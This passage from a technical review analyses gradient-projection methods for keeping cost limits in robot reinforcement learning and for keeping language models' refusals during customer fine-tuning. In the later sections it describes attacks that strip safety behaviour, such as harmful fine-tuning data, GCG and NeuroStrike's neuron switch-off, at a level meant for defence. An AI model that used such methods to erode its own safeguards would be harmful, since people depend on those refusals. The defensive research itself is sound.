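The critic also has to be accurate for actions that $\pi_0$ rarely took, because the projection accepts any policy whose predicted cost is low enough, including one whose cost the critic underestimates. Saved data from deliberately varied actions would help, although on a real robot that means collecting examples of collisions.

The multiplier rule also needs to change. If engineers give it a saved cost of 20 under a limit of 25, the multiplier falls to zero and stays there, so the projection never corrects anything, no matter how badly the arm now sorts. The rule has to use the candidate policy's predicted cost or fresh measurements from the old task.

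The old cost is easier to estimate for a language model that answers single prompts, because the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives. At every update, developers can sample new answers to a saved set of harmful prompts and score them. This gives a current estimate of the old cost without a critic for states the model no longer visits, though the estimate still depends on how reliably the scorer detects harmful answers.

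## Results in safe, multi-task and continual reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested these update rules mostly on robots learning a single task, where the reward conflicts with the task's cost, or several costs or rewards conflict with each other. Because the robot practises the same task throughout, the algorithm can estimate every gradient from fresh data. Wołczyk and colleagues tested A-GEM on a sequence of tasks, but those tasks had no cost limits.

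### Reward against cost in one task

Gu and colleagues designed PCRPO to improve on CRPO, a method from 2021. CRPO raises the reward while the policy meets its cost limit and lowers the cost when it doesn't, so a policy near the limit can keep switching back and forth. PCRPO puts a band around the limit, from $\ell + h^-$ to $\ell + h^+$. Above the band it only lowers the cost, and below the band it only raises the reward. Inside the band it averages the two gradients, after projecting each against the other if they conflict. With one reward and one cost, this is half of PCGrad's update. (The paper's prose swaps the rules for bands that lie entirely on one side of the limit, but its pseudocode matches this description.)

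The band affects where training settles. To first order, every update inside the band lowers the cost unless the gradients are exactly opposed, so the cost tends to drift to the band's lower edge. With a limit of 40 and a band from 20 to 60, the policy could end up using only half of its permitted cost. Gu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot with these settings and report that its cost converged to the boundary. When they gradually narrowed the band to zero width, the cost converged to the limit itself.

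The part of the band above the limit is riskier. In the earlier example, the reward is $-(x-2)^2 - y^2$, the cost is $x^2 + y^2$ and the limit is 1. Suppose the band extends to 1.2 and the policy is at $(1.05, 0)$, where the cost is 1.10. The gradients are exactly opposed, so both projections are zero and the policy stays over the limit. Noisy gradients are rarely exactly opposed, but even at a cosine of -0.99, the projected average lowers the cost only about 1% as fast as a pure cost step with the same step size. An engineer with a strict limit should therefore set $h^+$ to zero.

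The convergence theorem for PCRPO doesn't rule this out. It covers conflicting gradients only when the angle between them is below 180 degrees, but they point in exactly opposite directions at the best permitted policy when the limit is active. The theorem shows improvement in the reward minus the cost, since the gradient of that difference is the sum of the two gradients, and the difference can increase while the cost rises.

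PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO, with a lower cost, on the walking robot and on a humanoid learning to stand up. The cost in these tasks depends largely on how hard the robot drives its motors. Gu and colleagues left the cost out of training for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, which isn't an option when an old safety limit has to be preserved.

They then compared PCRPO with PCPO, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian on running robots with a speed limit. On the one-legged Hopper, PCRPO earned the most reward and reliably stayed within the limit, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had trouble staying within it. On the four-legged Ant, PCRPO and PCPO both met the limit, with PCRPO earning more reward, but CUP and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it. The paper gives these results only as learning curves.

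Some of PCRPO's advantage may come from tuning. Its band differed for each robot, for example 0.25 to 0.75 for Ant and 16 to 25 for Hopper. The limit of 0.5 on Ant was also far stricter than the 25 that Belouadah and colleagues later used. However, CUP had the same multiplier learning rate as PPO-Lagrangian here, so its failure can't be explained by the slow rate that may have hurt it in Belouadah and colleagues' tests. Another comparison used the same policy learning rate for every method, but this was more than three times the rate that CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had used before, so their poor results there are weak evidence against them.

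PCRPO differs from CRPO in both the band and the projection, so separating their effects requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. Gu and colleagues tried one on the humanoid by replacing mutual projection with what they describe as PCGrad. Their formula projects only the cost gradient, whereas PCGrad projects both gradients. For a reward gradient of $(4,0)$ and $g_{\text{cost}} = (-1,1)$, their formula gives $(2, 0.5)$, which raises the cost by 1.5. Plain averaging gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, which raises it by only 1. So if the experiment followed the formula, PCRPO beat a rule that limits the cost less well than plain averaging does. Whether PCRPO would also beat plain averaging inside the same band remains untested.

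### Is the projected update always longer?

When gradients conflict, mutual projection can give a shorter update than averaging, although Gu and colleagues argue that it is better because its update is always at least as long. In an example that is not from their paper, the reward gradient is $g_r = (10, 0)$ and the cost gradient is $g_{\text{cost}} = (-1, 0.1)$. The projected gradients are about $(0.10, 0.99)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, so their average has length 0.55. The plain average is $(4.5, 0.05)$, with length 4.5.

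Multiplying out the projections gives the exact condition. If $g_r^+$ and $g_{\text{cost}}^+$ are the projected gradients, then

$$|g_r^+ + g_{\text{cost}}^+|^2 = (1-\cos^2)\,|g_r - g_{\text{cost}}|^2 ,$$

so the projected update is at least as long as the plain average only when

$$\xi = (1-\cos^2)\,\frac{|g_r - g_{\text{cost}}|^2}{|g_r + g_{\text{cost}}|^2} \ge 1 .$$

Projection never shortens the sum of two conflicting gradients of equal length, but it can if one is much longer. If one is ten times as long as the other, the sum shrinks once the cosine between them is below about -0.37. The paper's proof wrongly assumes that adding more of each gradient must lengthen the sum. When $g_r$ is the longer gradient and points almost directly against $g_{\text{cost}}$, projecting it adds nearly ten copies of $g_{\text{cost}}$, which cancel most of the reward gradient.

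The same $\xi$ appears in Yu and colleagues' theorem about a single PCGrad step, where the curvature condition requires $\xi \le 1$. These two arguments for mutual projection can therefore both apply to the same pair of gradients only when $\xi = 1$.

The mistake does little harm to the algorithm, since a longer update isn't necessarily better. In the counterexample, the plain average is long because the reward dominates it, and following it raises the cost by 4.5. The projected average lowers the cost by 0.005. PCRPO also restricts the KL divergence of each update, so the combined gradient's length matters less than its direction.

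### Several costs at once

A robot with several cost limits can face conflicts between the costs. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that has to avoid collisions and stay above a minimum speed. Its method, GradS, works with Lagrangian algorithms, which give each cost a multiplier. At every update, GradS puts the cost gradients in random order and keeps the first. It keeps each later one only if its cosine similarity with every gradient already kept lies between the thresholds $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$. This removes gradients that conflict with or nearly duplicate those already kept. GradS then picks one of the $K$ remaining gradients at random and multiplies it by $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of costs.

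Yao and colleagues tested GradS on single tasks, such as driving around a circle. Some versions of a task penalised high speed and crossing a boundary, two costs they expected to be nearly redundant. Others also penalised low speed, to create a conflict. They compared GradS with three alternatives, which used all the cost gradients, one chosen at random (a Lagrangian version of CRPO), or only the gradient of the cost furthest over its limit.

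The table gives the average reward over four base algorithms, followed by the highest cost as a multiple of its limit. The averages are recomputed from the individual results because some of the paper's printed averages don't match those results. For example, the paper gives 504 for the random rule on the ball task with three costs, but the individual results average 696.

| Circle task | GradS | All costs | One random cost | Worst violation |
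|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two costs | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
| Drone, two costs | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball, three costs | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car, three costs | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |

With three costs, GradS was the only rule that kept the average cost within the limits, and it earned far more reward than using all the gradients. Its results were weaker with two costs. On the ball task, it slightly exceeded the limit with all four base algorithms. In a navigation task with a car, the random rule earned slightly more reward than GradS at a slightly lower cost.

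These comparisons don't isolate the effect of removing conflicts, because GradS also removes redundant gradients and samples at random. On average, its update contains $1/N$ of each gradient it keeps. The rule that uses all the gradients includes each one in full, so with the same multipliers it weights each cost gradient $N$ times as heavily. This may explain part of that rule's lower reward, although the multipliers adapt during training. The random rule is a closer comparison because its average update also contains $1/N$ of each gradient, but without filtering. However, GradS kept costs much lower than the random rule even in the tasks with two costs, where Yao and colleagues expected redundancy rather than conflict. A test of how GradS scales doesn't isolate the effect of removing conflicts either, because the costs it added had similar speed thresholds and boundaries.

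Dropping a conflicting cost gradient is also an odd way to enforce a hard limit. If an update drops the collision gradient because it conflicts with the minimum-speed gradient, the collision rate may rise even when it is already at its limit. Because the order is random, each cost's gradient should eventually be used, but nothing keeps that cost within its limit until then. The convergence bound includes a term proportional to the number of removed gradients, and this term doesn't shrink with more training. Yao and colleagues see this as a way to escape poor local optima, but it also means the theorem doesn't guarantee that a retained constraint stays within its old limit.

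### Several rewards under cost limits

A robot can also have several rewards, such as speed and energy efficiency, and a cost limit on top. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turn each reward into a constraint. Their method, CoMOGA, looks for the smallest policy change that improves every reward by a set amount and keeps every cost within its limit:

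$$\min_\Delta \; \Delta^\top H \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^\top \Delta \ge \omega_i e_i, \qquad -g_{\text{cost},k}^\top \Delta \le \sigma_k .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of reward $i$, $\omega_i$ is the importance the user assigns to that reward, and $\sigma_k$ is the slack in cost limit $k$. $H$ can be the identity or the Fisher information matrix. The amount $e_i$ is the most that reward $i$ could gain from a step of the permitted size $\epsilon$ if it were the only objective. If the solution is larger than $\epsilon$, CoMOGA shrinks it. While the policy exceeds any cost limit, CoMOGA drops the reward constraints.

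Suppose two equally important rewards have gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, $H$ is the identity and no cost limit is active. After shrinking, CoMOGA's step is $\epsilon\,(0.38, 0.92)$. Each reward gains about 38% of what it could have gained on its own. Multiplying the first reward by 10 doesn't change the step, because $e_1$ grows with the gradient. MGDA and CAGrad don't have this property.

Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on navigation tasks with one or two robots, and on tasks where two- and four-legged robots had to follow speed commands and save energy within limits on balance, body height and the timing of foot contact. In every task, CoMOGA met all the limits and found the best range of trade-offs between the rewards, as measured by hypervolume, the volume of reward combinations that the policies match or exceed. It also had the highest hypervolume in three of six tasks without cost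 limits. The curves come from five random seeds, and their shaded bands show only a quarter of the standard deviation, which makes the runs look more consistent than they were.

The baselines were LP3, an earlier method for several rewards under constraints, and two multi-reward methods to which Kim and colleagues added Lagrange multipliers. LP3 and one of the others broke a cost limit in at least one navigation task. The two adapted methods use much smaller batches and more frequent updates than CoMOGA, so comparisons with them don't show how much CoMOGA's treatment of gradient conflict helped. LP3 trains much more like CoMOGA, but it also handles the cost limits differently, by adjusting their weights during training, so that comparison doesn't isolate this effect either.

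An ablation replaced CoMOGA's update with CAGrad plus Lagrange multipliers. This version broke the height limit on the four-legged robot. It met all the limits on the two-legged robot, but with a much lower hypervolume. Since CAGrad also handles gradient conflicts, the ablation is better evidence about how to combine conflict handling with cost limits than about whether conflict handling helps. A better test of whether it helps would keep CoMOGA's cost constraints but add up the rewards with fixed weights. Kim and colleagues compared CoMOGA with a weighted sum on a toy problem with two parameters, where the sum failed from some starting points. However, they only used equal weights, and at one of those points one gradient was much larger than the other.

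In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu and colleagues use a relative of CAGrad for the rewards. Their conflict-averse natural policy gradient solves

$$\max_d \min_i \; w_i\, g_i^\top d - \tfrac{\psi_1}{2}\, d^\top F d - \tfrac{\psi_2}{2}\,|d - g_0|^2 ,$$

where $w_i$ are the weights of the rewards and $g_0$ is their weighted average gradient. The term with $\psi_1$ discourages large changes in the policy's behaviour, and the one with $\psi_2$ keeps the update close to $g_0$. The costs don't enter this problem, because the method takes separate cost-only steps when the policy breaks a limit.

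This separation makes one of the experiments close to a proper ablation. CRPO also takes cost-only steps when a limit is broken, but in that experiment it otherwise followed the sum of the rewards. On a running robot rewarded for keeping a target speed and saving energy, the conflict-averse method did better than CRPO on both reward and cost. The comparison covered only one environment and one choice of weights for CRPO.

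The new method had mixed results against LP3. On a walking robot, it earned more than 800 for moving, compared with about 250 for LP3. LP3 was better at standing tall, earning about 800 compared with more than 600 for the new method, so which policy is better depends on the user's priorities. On a humanoid, the new method matched or beat LP3 on both rewards.

The paper's theorem covers a policy drawn at random from those that seemed to meet the limits during training, not the last policy. It allows this policy to exceed a limit by a tolerance that shrinks with the square root of the number of updates. With two rewards, 10,000 pairs of states and actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and reward weights bounded by 1, the tolerance is still at least 8,000 after a million updates. If the cost of a single step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the theorem guarantees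 nothing at that point.

### Changing the action instead of the weights

Li, Kooij and Spaan's 2026 off-policy method resolves conflicts while the robot collects data. It applies the idea behind MGDA to two gradients with respect to the action, one for predicted reward and one for predicted cost. If the earlier gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ were with respect to two motor commands instead of two parameters, a small shift in the commands along MGDA's combination, $(0.15, 0.77)$, would raise predicted reward and lower predicted cost.

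This is also a single-task method. Safer actions during data collection can prevent collisions and change the network's training data, but they don't constrain the parameter update. An arm could explore carefully around the drawers, and training on that data could still make it more likely to exceed its collision limit when sorting.

### A-GEM on a sequence of robot tasks

Wołczyk and colleagues' Continual World is the closest of these experiments to the sequential case, since the robot arm stopped practising each task when it moved on to the next. A-GEM had worked well on image classification but gave almost no protection against forgetting in Continual World.

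Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the constraint on the critic is the cause, which would explain slow learning on new tasks better than it would explain forgetting of old ones. They also conjecture that gradients in reinforcement learning have high variance.

Variance in the estimate of the old gradient could leave much of the conflict in place. Let $b$ be the estimate's ratio of noise to signal, as before. The projection divides by the squared length of the estimate, which noise inflates to about $1+b$ times its true value. In a large network, where the noise is spread over many directions, the projection therefore removes only about $1/(1+b)$ of the true conflict. If $b$ is 9, nine-tenths of the conflict remains. Drawing fresh samples for each update doesn't help, because every projection is too weak in the same way. A batch nine times as large would reduce $b$ to 1, but half of the conflict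 would still remain.

A-GEM's memory batch of 128 samples also mixes all the old tasks, so after nine tasks it would include only about 14 samples from each. Wołczyk and colleagues did not measure $b$, so this remains a possible explanation. Projecting only the policy's gradient and varying the size of the memory batch could test it. If variance is the cause, forgetting should fall as the batch grows.

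### Projection against a well-tuned weighted sum

The experiments described so far don't show whether a simpler method would have done as well. In Kurin and colleagues' multi-task experiments, a plain sum of the objectives did as well as more complex methods. In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums can be competitive, but argue that they may fall short when safety constraints are critical.

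A sum of reward and safety cost with fixed weights can fail to select a policy that exactly meets a cost limit. Suppose a robot arm can earn 2 more units of reward for each unit of collision cost, up to a cost of 50, and the limit is 25. If the penalty coefficient is below 2, the best policy has a cost of 50. If it is above 2, the best policy has a cost of zero. At exactly 2, every cost from 0 to 50 is equally good, so no fixed coefficient selects 25. Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot behaved much like this under fixed penalties.

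But a cost limit naturally calls for a weighted sum with adaptive weights, which the Lagrangian method provides. In the example, its multiplier fluctuates around 2 and can bring the average cost close to 25, although individual policies may exceed that. To show that projection justifies its added complexity, researchers need to compare it with an equally carefully tuned Lagrangian method. Yao and colleagues note that such methods are sensitive to the multipliers' starting values and learning rates, which makes an untuned baseline easy to beat. Results from existing comparisons are mixed. PPO-Lagrangian performed worse than PCRPO in tests by PCRPO's designers, but Belouadah and colleagues found that it beat CUP on several tasks.

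Gradient noise is a reason to prefer the weighted sum to projection. If the update is $g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\hat g_{\text{cost}}$ and $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the current batch, the errors in $\hat g_{\text{cost}}$ average out over many updates and the cost gradient keeps its full weight. Projection computes its coefficient from the noisy estimate itself, which makes the coefficient too small. With $g_{\text{new}} = (4,0)$ and $g_{\text{cost}} = (-1,1)$, the correct coefficient is 2. If these were directions in a large network and $b$ were 9, projection would apply about 0.2 on average, and the cost would rise by 3.6 instead of staying level. A multiplier that follows the measured cost would keep growing until the cost stopped rising. The PCRPO paper and *Safe and Balanced* both warn of a related problem, that weights computed from noisy gradients bias the combined update. Gu and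 colleagues suggest averaging the weights over successive updates so that they depend less on the current batch.

Projection works better when the gradients are accurate but measuring the total cost is slow or expensive, because it can act before the cost rises.

Kurin and colleagues' advice to tune and regularise the simple baseline also applies to cost limits. Their main result doesn't carry over directly, because it concerns performance on tasks trained together. A method can have excellent average performance and still break a cost limit. An old task that no longer supplies data also can't contribute to a weighted sum, so this approach needs stored samples or return visits to the old task, as projection does.

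None of these studies projected a new task's reward gradient against an earlier task's cost gradient. Coursey and colleagues trained on a sequence of tasks with cost limits but did not use gradient projection, while Wołczyk and colleagues used projection on a sequence of tasks without costs. In a direct test, researchers would train a robot arm to sort under a collision limit and then train it on the drawers. Training without any protection would show how much compliance with the limit declines. The researchers would then compare one-sided projection with a tuned multiplier, giving both the same old-task data and computing time. Throughout, they would regularly measure collisions during sorting in separate trials that neither method could learn from.

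## Results in language models with safety training

Several groups have run something close to that test on language models, by projecting a new task's gradient against the gradient of earlier refusal training. In the usual setting, a company lets customers fine-tune its chat model on their own data. Some customers include harmful examples, but even harmless data can make the model refuse less often. The company wants the model to learn the customer's task without losing its refusals.

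### What stands in for the old cost

The gradient of the attack success rate (ASR) cannot be used for training, so a substitute is needed. The simplest is the cross-entropy loss on stored refusals, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is a harmful prompt and $y$ is a refusal. $g_{\text{cost}}$ is then the negative gradient of this loss.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, replace this loss with

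$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $x$ ranges over the stored prompts. It compares the two models' full probabilities for each next word, so one example carries more information than a single refusal text. The loss and its gradient are both zero when fine-tuning starts. After a small displacement $\Delta$, $g_{\text{cost}}$ is about $-F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix on those prompts. It pulls the model back towards its starting point, most strongly in the directions that change its answers to harmful prompts. The loss also preserves the original model's mistakes, since it rewards answering whatever the original would have answered.

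Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use much less data in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), computes a small set of protected directions from one example of the model refusing to explain how to bypass safety checks.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) protects directions in the model's internal activations rather than in its parameters. It penalises fine-tuning that moves activations along directions linked to refusal, and doesn't project gradients. After training on 10 harmful examples with this method, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of at most 2% on three benchmarks, compared with 69% to 75% after ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. However, its accuracy on one set of math problems was 67%, against 76% with ordinary fine-tuning, which shows that preserving refusals can noticeably reduce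 accuracy on other tasks.

### Projecting the customer's gradient

SafeGrad applies the one-sided projection of GEM and A-GEM to the customer's gradient and then adds the safety gradient with a fixed weight $\rho$:

$$d = g_{\text{new}} + (\lambda_t + \rho)\, g_{\text{cost}} .$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the projection's coefficient, which is zero when the gradients agree. The $\rho$ term remains in that case, so SafeGrad keeps pushing towards the original refusals even when there is no conflict. With $g_{\text{new}} = (4,0)$, $g_{\text{cost}} = (-1,1)$ and $\rho = 1$, the projection gives $(2,2)$ and the final update is $(1,3)$, which raises the reward by 4 and lowers the cost by 2.

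Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on customer datasets of 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. They trained low-rank adapters for 10 epochs and gave SafeGrad 100 safety examples. A separate model then judged the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from Gemma-3-4B after it learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

| Harmful share of data | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | Lisa | PTST | SafeGrad |
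|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 19.7 | 4.2 |

SafeInstr mixes refusal examples into the customer's data. Lisa alternates between the two datasets and limits how much the model changes between switches. PTST fine-tunes without the safety instructions that normally precede a conversation and restores them afterwards. SafeInstr matched SafeGrad when 5% of the data was harmful, but failed as that share grew.

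SafeGrad was slightly less accurate than plain fine-tuning on sentiment, averaging 93.7% against 94.3%, but more accurate on math problems, at 66.2% against 60.0%. It also worked on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with average unsafe rates of 2.9% and 5.8%.

The choice of loss accounts for part of this success. With 20% harmful data, the unsafe rate was 32.7% for SafeInstr, 11.7% for SafeGrad with the cross-entropy loss, and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss. With only 10 safety examples, the rate was 31.5% for the cross-entropy version and 4.6% for the KL version.

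The first of those gaps, between SafeInstr and the cross-entropy version, doesn't measure the effect of projection. SafeInstr mixes 100 refusals with 1,000 customer examples, so refusals make up about 9% of its data. SafeGrad adds a full safety gradient at every update, whether or not it projects. A fairer baseline would add the same safety gradient with a tuned weight but without projection, and the main experiments don't include one.

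Yi and colleagues also plot the cosine, which is consistently negative before projection and exactly zero afterwards. They present this as proof that the method removes the conflict. But projection makes the cosine zero by construction for the batch it uses. If that batch gives a noisy estimate of $g_{\text{cost}}$, much of the true conflict can remain, as it may have in the A-GEM robot experiments. Measuring the cosine again with a fresh batch of safety examples would show how much is left.

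### Whether ordinary data conflict with refusals

Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient on purely benign data. The cosine fell to -0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to -0.16 when all of it was. Even at -0.16, projection keeps about 97% of the first-order gain on the customer's task, which helps explain why SafeGrad reduces accuracy so little.

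Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about benign data. They tracked the cosine while Llama-3.1-8B learned math or code, and they describe it as mostly negative but also as oscillating around zero. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found conflict in a large fraction of steps on the film-review dataset that Yi and colleagues used, but their safety loss is different because it also trains the model to refuse with some of its neurons switched off.

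These results may not contradict each other. If the true cosine is close to zero, batch noise makes about half the measurements negative, and a small change in the data or the safety loss can flip the sign of the average. None of the three papers reports the noise level, which readers would need to distinguish a slight conflict from no conflict.

The loss of refusals after fine-tuning on benign data is much clearer. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries and measured its attack success rate (ASR) on a standard set of harmful requests. The table shows the ASR in percent for plain fine-tuning and four earlier defences.

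| Method | Start | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| SafeInstr | 1.5 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Lisa | 1.5 | 14.8 | 21.2 | 32.4 |
| BackdoorAlign | 1.5 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 28.9 |
| DeepAlign | 1.5 | 10.8 | 16.0 | 25.0 |

BackdoorAlign trains refusals together with a secret trigger that the company later adds to every prompt. DeepAlign limits how much training can change the first few words of an answer. Every defence slowed the loss of safety, but none stopped it. Math training did less damage, raising the attack success rate to 14.5% after 20 epochs without a defence. A small gradient conflict that persists for thousands of updates could produce such a rise, but so could curvature in the refusal loss.

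Zhang and colleagues blame the fixed weights that these defences put on safety and on the customer's task. Their evidence is confusing because they define $\alpha$ as the weight on the safety loss, yet report that increasing it improves the customer's task and harms safety. Even if the labels are simply reversed, the experiment compares only fixed weights and doesn't test one that grows as refusals decline, as a Lagrange multiplier would.

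### A low-rank safety subspace

Zhang and colleagues found that refusal gradients are concentrated in a few directions. They applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength, to each layer's gradient matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest patterns accounted for 85% of the squared length of the refusal gradient, compared with 45% for math and 35% for code. The contrast was similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

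The low rank of safety gradients may be due more to the length and wording of refusals than to safety itself. The gradient of a linear layer is a sum of products $\delta x^\top$, one for each token (a word or part of a word), so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. Refusals are short and often begin with the same words, whereas math solutions are longer and more varied. Researchers could check this by taking the same measurements on short, repetitive answers that have nothing to do with safety.

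SPF also relies on the finding that one refusal is enough to locate these directions. Zhang and colleagues compared the directions from a single example with those from a full batch and found an overlap above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether this is far above chance depends on the size of the batch's subspace. If that subspace has $q$ of the $r$ available dimensions, a smaller random subspace would have an average overlap of $q/r$ with it. With 4,096 dimensions available, the average would be about 0.002 if the batch's subspace had 10 dimensions and about 0.8 if it had 3,300.

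An experiment that varied the safety example gives better support. Three different generic refusals gave nearly the same attack success rate as a batch of 64 examples. A refusal about one kind of harm, such as breaking into a wireless network, worked well for that kind but didn't always protect against others.

### How SPF changes the update

At each step, SPF computes the customer's gradient from a batch of 64 examples and the safety gradient from its one refusal. If their inner product is not negative, it uses the customer's gradient unchanged. Otherwise it takes the $k$ strongest output directions of the safety gradient at each layer, usually about 10, and removes them from the customer's gradient:

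$$G = G_{\text{new}} - U_k U_k^\top G_{\text{new}} .$$

$G_{\text{new}}$ is the customer's gradient for one weight matrix, and the columns of $U_k$ are the directions to remove.

SPF removes far more than the conflicting part of the customer's gradient, including parts that agree with the safety gradient. With $k = 10$, it removes 40,960 directions from a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, while SafeGrad removes a single direction from the whole network. Those 40,960 directions are still only 0.24% of the matrix.

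The remaining update can therefore conflict more than the original did. Suppose a layer has the gradients

$$G_{\text{cost}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Their inner product is $2 - 3 = -1$. With $k = 1$, SPF removes the first row of $G_{\text{new}}$, where the gradients agree, and keeps the part where they conflict. The inner product falls to $-3$, so the old cost rises three times as fast as it would have without the correction. One-sided projection would have made the inner product zero. In practice, ten directions may capture almost all of the gradient of one short refusal, which would make such cases rare but still possible.

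### Safer than before fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested SPF after 5 epochs on three kinds of data. Each pair in the table gives the ASR in percent after plain fine-tuning, then after SPF.

| Model | Start | 100 harmful examples | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 / 1.9 | 7.6 / 0.0 | 28.5 / 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 / 24.0 | 29.4 / 1.8 | 34.5 / 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 / 12.4 | 14.5 / 0.3 | 21.8 / 1.5 |

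Elsewhere the paper gives 27.0 instead of 21.8 for Qwen after plain fine-tuning on code. SPF barely affected what the models learned. With SPF, Llama scored 84.7% on math and 0.980 on code, compared with 84.9% and 0.983 with plain fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack success rate stayed close to zero with longer training.

Fine-tuning on benign data with SPF made Mistral safer than it was before. Mistral answered 23.6% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and 1.8% after learning math with SPF. GCG, an automated attack, succeeded 69.8% of the time against the original model and 10.4% of the time after code training with SPF. These results are surprising because SPF never trains on refusals and only removes parts of the updates that come from math or code.

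Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the steps on which the gradients agree, which SPF does not change. A simple calculation partly supports this. If the inner product varies from step to step around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of $s$, the rises and falls in the refusal loss cancel out under plain training. If SPF removes every rise and keeps every fall, the loss drops by an average of about $0.4s$ times the step size at each step. Random variation between batches would then be enough to make the chosen refusal steadily more likely.

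As a model becomes more likely to refuse, it may also start refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The main experiments test only knowledge, math and code, which would not reveal this problem, and neither would SafeGrad's evaluation. An ASR of zero is a good result only if the model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Letting chance decide which gradient gives way

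NeuronGuard addresses attacks after fine-tuning, including NeuroStrike, which switches off the neurons most closely linked to refusal. It first trains a simple classifier at each layer to tell harmful prompts from benign ones, and uses these classifiers to pick the 5% of neurons that most indicate harm. It then adds three losses. One trains ordinary refusals, another trains refusals with those neurons switched off, and the third keeps the model's output similar with and without them. NeuronGuard picks the neurons again every 200 steps because refusal behaviour spreads to other neurons.

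When the safety gradient conflicts with the customer's, NeuronGuard chooses one of the two at random, projects it against the other, and adds the results. For $g_{\text{new}} = (4,0)$ and $g_{\text{cost}} = (-1,1)$, the two possible updates are

$$(2,2) + (-1,1) = (1,3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (4,0) + (0,1) = (4,1) .$$

The first lowers the cost by 2, but the second raises it by 3, more than the plain sum of the gradients would. The average of the two is $(2.5, 2)$, which raises the cost by 0.5. In general, the average update is halfway between the plain sum and PCGrad's update. Gao and colleagues chose this rule so that updates would not systematically favor either objective. This is a drawback for a retained constraint, because half of the conflicting steps favor the new task over the old limit.

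NeuronGuard still performed well. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on four benign tasks and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. After Llama was trained on the sentiment task without a defence, attacks using five kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded 15% to 35% of the time, and NeuroStrike succeeded 89% of the time. With NeuronGuard, these rates were at most 1% for the prompts and 4% for NeuroStrike. Accuracy fell by only one percentage point on sentiment, but on math problems it fell from 65% to 62% for Llama and from 65% to 58% for Qwen.

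Much of the protection against NeuroStrike comes from selecting the neurons repeatedly. When Gao and colleagues selected them once and kept them fixed, the ASR under NeuroStrike rose from 4% to 29%. They report that removing the projection and projecting both gradients each either raised the ASR or lowered accuracy. But the main comparison covered only prompt filters and methods that harden or edit the model. It did not include SafeInstr, which also trains on refusals during fine-tuning.

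### Protecting general ability during safety training

Safety training can also damage what a model already knows. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, therefore treat general ability as the old objective and safety as the new one. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), computes one reference gradient from data about helpfulness and another from data about truthfulness. It makes the two perpendicular and of length 1, stores them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and corrects the safety gradient:

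$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U\,(U^\top g_{\text{safe}}) .$$

OGPSA makes this correction whether or not the gradients conflict. If the reference gradient is $(4,0)$, safety gradients of $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ both become $(0,1)$, even though the second would have improved general ability. GEM would have left the second unchanged. By always making the correction, OGPSA avoids the one-way drift that may explain SPF's results, but it gives up some improvements in general ability.

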